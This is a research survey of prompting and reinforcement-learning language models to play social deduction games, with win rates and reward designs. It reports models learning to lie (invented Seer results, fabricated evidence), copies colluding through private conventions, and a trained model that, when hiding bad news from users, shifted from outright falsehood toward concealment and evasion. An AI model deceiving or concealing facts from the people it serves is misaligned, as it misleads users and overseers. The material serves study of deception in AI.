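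The playbook written from the rules alone hurt whichever side used it. GPT-5-mini had criticised and revised the text twice but had never tried it in a game. The playbook recommended "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote against somebody to see who defends them. Villagers who followed this advice cast 48% of their votes against a werewolf, compared with 68% without it. When the werewolves had the playbook, both announced probe votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers then cast 82% of their votes against a werewolf.

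In Resistance, the same method produced even worse advice. Both spies were to sabotage every mission they went on together, although one sabotage card is enough to make a mission fail. Players learn how many sabotage cards were played, so two from a team of two expose both spies. Spies given this advice won 2% of their games, down from 33%.

More practice didn't reliably produce better advice. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini played ten more games with its first playbook, wrote a second one, and repeated the process until it had four. Villagers won 40% of games with the third playbook and 77% with the fourth. A difference that large must come from what the two playbooks recommend, so we can't learn much from one playbook about how much advice in general can help.

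The first playbook's success was also limited to Werewolf. Playbooks from ten practice games of Spyfall or Resistance changed GPT-5-mini's win rates in those games by at most four percentage points. A single playbook based on all three games lowered the majority side's rating by 97 points on average, which is like its win rate falling from 66% to about 53%. Playbooks based only on the other two games didn't help either. For Qwen3-32B, even playbooks written for the game being played brought no clear gain.

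Telling players how to think can help them win, even without giving them any strategy. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* prompted Werewolf villagers to write down whom they suspected, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. Villagers played by Qwen3-4B won 21% of games without these instructions, 34% with both, and 12% when told only to plan how to influence others. The researchers suggest that players who push harder for a vote hurt their own side when their suspicions are wrong.

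### How a model learns from games

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Copies of the model play many games, a program gives each player a reward, and an update makes the speeches and votes that led to high rewards more likely. The updated copies then play again. The reward can depend on the result of the game or on something more specific, such as whether a villager suspected the right player.

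*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* uses a common version of this method. The program plays each starting deal eight times and compares the results. Suppose that the learning player's side wins two of the eight games. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each winning game then counts

(1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.7

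and each losing game counts −0.6. The update makes everything the player wrote in the two winning games more likely, and everything it wrote in the other six less likely. If all eight games end the same way, the model learns nothing from that deal. Each update uses 36 deals, so 180 updates require about 52,000 games. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps to keep the speeches readable.

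In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built an early Werewolf system without changing the language model's weights. The model suggested several possible moves, and they trained a small separate network to choose among them, because a model may identify the right strategy without following it. In all 100 test games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 correctly concluded that it should choose at random, but it still chose rock too often. In Werewolf, when two players both claimed to be the Seer, one of them had to be a werewolf, yet villagers without the trained network usually refused to vote. With the network, they abstained much less often.

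Training helped both sides by similar amounts, so the balance between them hardly changed. Against fully trained werewolves, villagers won 23% of games when the language model chose its own moves and 30% when the network chose them. Against fully trained villagers, the same change raised the werewolves' win rate from 61% to 70%. In log-odds, the villagers gained 0.36 and the werewolves 0.40. Werewolves would therefore win about 69% of games between untrained copies, compared with 70% between trained ones.

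A later system did train the language model. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted the speeches of Llama 3 copies into a small number of strategies, such as claiming to be the Seer or defending a partner. They used self-play to calculate which strategies worked best, trained the model to prefer speeches that used those strategies, and repeated the process.

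Over three rounds, the werewolves' win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 54% to 73%, and the villagers' rose from 18% to 27%. Some werewolves admitted their role in the first round, but by the third they were inventing Seer results. The villagers' accuracy at identifying werewolves also rose, from 59% to 72%. By the same calculation as before, the werewolves' share of wins in games between copies would have risen from about 66% to 73%, but with 100 games per figure, that increase could be chance.

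### Rewarding a change in suspicion

Whether a player wins or loses is a poor guide to which speech was useful. A villager can make an excellent case against a werewolf and still lose because nobody listens. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded crewmates in Among Us for listening and speaking as well as for winning.

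Between speeches, their program prompts each of the four crewmates for a vote and records the probability that the model gives to the real impostor. The training for listening penalises a crewmate by −ln(p), where p is that probability, so a probability of 0.1 brings a penalty of 2.3 and a probability of 0.9 brings only 0.1. The speaking reward is the change in the sum of the crewmates' probabilities, so a crewmate whose speech raises the sum from 0.8 to 1.3 gets 0.5. The impostor's speaking reward has the opposite sign, so it learns to reduce suspicion of itself.

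Crewmates trained with the listening and speaking rewards won about twice as often as crewmates trained without them. Most of that gain came from the listening reward. Sarkar and colleagues then trained the two sides in turn, each against the other's latest version, and the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%. Impostors learned to imitate the crewmates' way of speaking and to accuse their accusers, which sometimes worked. Crewmates also learned to lie, making up evidence against the real impostor when that was the most convincing thing to say.

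These experiments also show how training among copies can go wrong. When all four crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking and voted out whoever spoke, since only the impostor still talked. In other runs they stayed in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These crews won nearly every game at first, but they hadn't learned to recognise a lie. An impostor who knew the convention could keep quiet, and a crewmate who didn't know it would be voted out. Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by including one crewmate that never learned, so the others could no longer rely on a private convention.

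### Training reading and influence separately

The October 2026 study that tested villagers' prompts also trained models, and it too found that rewarding only the result is unreliable. In each game, the model being trained played one seat, on either side, and the other players were models that didn't learn. In Werewolf, the win rate of that model's side reached 88% during training but ended at 38%.

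More specific rewards worked better for both detection and deception. When Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for naming the werewolves from a transcript, its score rose from 46% to 65%. The score improved in all four repeated runs, by 15 to 36 points. In a separate experiment, five models each played a Minion, who knows the werewolf and tries to make the others vote for somebody innocent. The share of votes for the Minion's chosen victim rose for all five models, by 2 to 29 points. DeepSeek-7B improved most, and its side's win rate rose by 48 points.

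A hidden-side player can also improve by getting better at detection rather than at lying. A model trained only as Avalon's Assassin, the Evil player who tries to name Merlin at the end, won more often even as its replies during the game became short and agreeable. It learned to focus on the final guess, and its success came from working out who Merlin was.

Finally, the researchers trained whole teams of villagers on a combination of reading and influence, against werewolves that didn't learn. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained villagers then played 100 games against each of nine models playing as werewolves. Their win rates ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

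So these villagers learned more than the habits of one opponent. It's less clear how much training helped them, because the study doesn't report how untrained villagers did against the same nine models, and the trained villagers also had the prompts about suspicion and influence. Only the villagers were trained, so the results show how far training can tilt the balance, but not where it would settle if the werewolves were trained too.

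### Lies that work on one opponent

The November 2026 study of Qwen3 models trained its model to play both sides. The model first learned to imitate winning players from 292 SocialGym games. It then trained by reinforcement learning in one seat at a time, sometimes on the majority side and sometimes on the hidden side. Frozen copies of the model played its teammates, and the much larger Gemma3-27B played the opposing team. The reward depended on winning or losing, with a penalty for invalid moves.

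Qwen3-4B won 33% of its games against Gemma before training, 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement learning. These figures cover the three games it trained on: Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, a word-guessing game with one secretly informed player. In Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which it hadn't trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 40% after imitation and to 54% after reinforcement learning. Advice from a playbook written by GPT-5 helped much less. It raised the untrained model's win rate from 33% to 42% on the first three games, and from 39% to 43% on the others, which could be luck.

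The 54% overstates how well the method works, because the researchers picked the stage of training that did best on the new games. A second run with the same method scored 38% at that stage. Ten more runs, which used half as many deals per update, ended at 46% on average, and all of them beat the 40% from imitation alone. Some skill carries over to new games, but the gain over imitation is probably closer to six points than fourteen.

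The two sides differed sharply when the researchers changed the opponent. This table combines all six games, and each figure is based on 360 plays. Qwen3.8-27B never appeared in training.

| Qwen3-4B's win rate | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side against Gemma3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side against Gemma3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
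| Hidden side against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Training helped the hidden side more than the majority side against Gemma, but it helped only the majority side against the new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. Whether training appears to favour liars therefore depends on which opponent a study uses.

The majority side mostly learned teamwork. In Werewolf, Seers announced what they had found in 63% of their speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. Such teamwork doesn't depend much on who the werewolves are. The hidden side accused players it knew to be innocent more often (34% of speeches, up from 22%) and stated known falsehoods less often (8%, down from 13%). An accusation is harder to disprove than a false fact, but it has to persuade a particular listener, and what persuaded Gemma evidently didn't persuade Qwen3.8-27B.

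Nobody has reported how the trained model does against its own copies. If the results against the new opponent are the better guide, the hidden side should win less often than before. In those results, the majority side gained about 0.66 in log-odds and the hidden side gained nothing, so a hidden side that used to win half its games would win 34% of them.

But the villagers' habit of repeating the first speaker's accusation might fail badly against a copy. In one game, the Seer spoke first and said it seemed suspicious that Kathleen and Laura were pushing to get Shirley voted out. The other three villagers repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. They voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. This worked because the first speaker really was the Seer. A werewolf running on the same model would be able to open with a similar speech, and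 the villagers might repeat that too.

The researchers also tried pure self-play, with one learning model on both sides. After 40 updates it won 69% of its games against Gemma, up from 57%, so training against copies had also helped it against a model it had never trained against. At that stage it did as well as the version trained against Gemma. But near the 90th update it began to write endless text, and restarting the training didn't help. The version that learned in one seat among fixed teammates did not collapse in any of its 12 runs.

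Even that version got worse at new games when it trained for too long. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the games it trained on and fell from 54% to 45% on new games. It mainly got worse at playing the hidden side. When one Chameleon was caught and asked to guess the secret word, it said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed its own clue.

The preference for statements that are hard to disprove also showed up outside the games. The researchers put the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after 240 updates, while concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations didn't clearly change.

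### A detector that never plays

Saad and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model only for detection. It read the scripted Avalon games without playing, so it never had to win a vote or hide a role. They first trained it to imitate model-written examples of an investigator's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the Evil players.

The choice of rewards made a large difference. The model that learned only the investigator's reasoning named exactly the right pair in 24% of the test games before any training and 36% after learning by imitation. With the first set of rewards, which gave partial credit for a list that included the Evil players along with innocent ones, it scored 33%. Saad and colleagues then added rewards for sound reasons and for suspecting Evil players more than Good ones, and the model reached 64%. These are averages of three runs on 25 games, and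 all three runs with the added rewards scored at least 60%.

In games between people, training didn't improve the same model's final verdicts, but it did make its suspicions during the game more accurate. A combined score for finding the Evil players and sparing the others rose from 0.46 to 0.60, so some of what the model learned from machine-written lies also applied to human ones. The subtitle of *AVCORP* mentions "resisting deception" as well as identifying it, but this experiment tests only identification.

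### When self-play makes copies more honest

Self-play doesn't always reward deception. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over a few books, hats and balls. Each copy had private values for the items, and both scored zero if their final proposals didn't match. After every 500 games, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with above-average scores.

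Over ten rounds of training, the proportion of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6%. A message counted as inconsistent if the player misstated its own values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an earlier agreement. In a version where the players shared their total score, the proportion fell from 24% to 4%.

The payoffs explain most of this. The untrained copies reached an agreement in 7% of games, so almost any conversation that ended in a deal scored above average. Confused or false messages made a deal less likely, and training made them rarer. Many of the original errors were probably mistakes, such as inventing an item that wasn't on the table, so the fall from 27% to 6% is as much a gain in competence as in honesty. Werewolves have different payoffs because they usually lose if they are honest.

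Training also raised the model's average score against people in the ordinary game, from 0.8 to 4.9 points out of 10. The model reached agreement more often, but its scores in the games that ended in agreement didn't rise.

Liao and colleagues also tried a strictly competitive version, in which each player's score was its own points minus the other's. Hidden-role games are strictly competitive too, since one side's win is the other's loss. In Liao's version, the copies got better at reaching agreements with each other, but the model didn't improve against GPT-4 and regularly failed to reach agreements with people.
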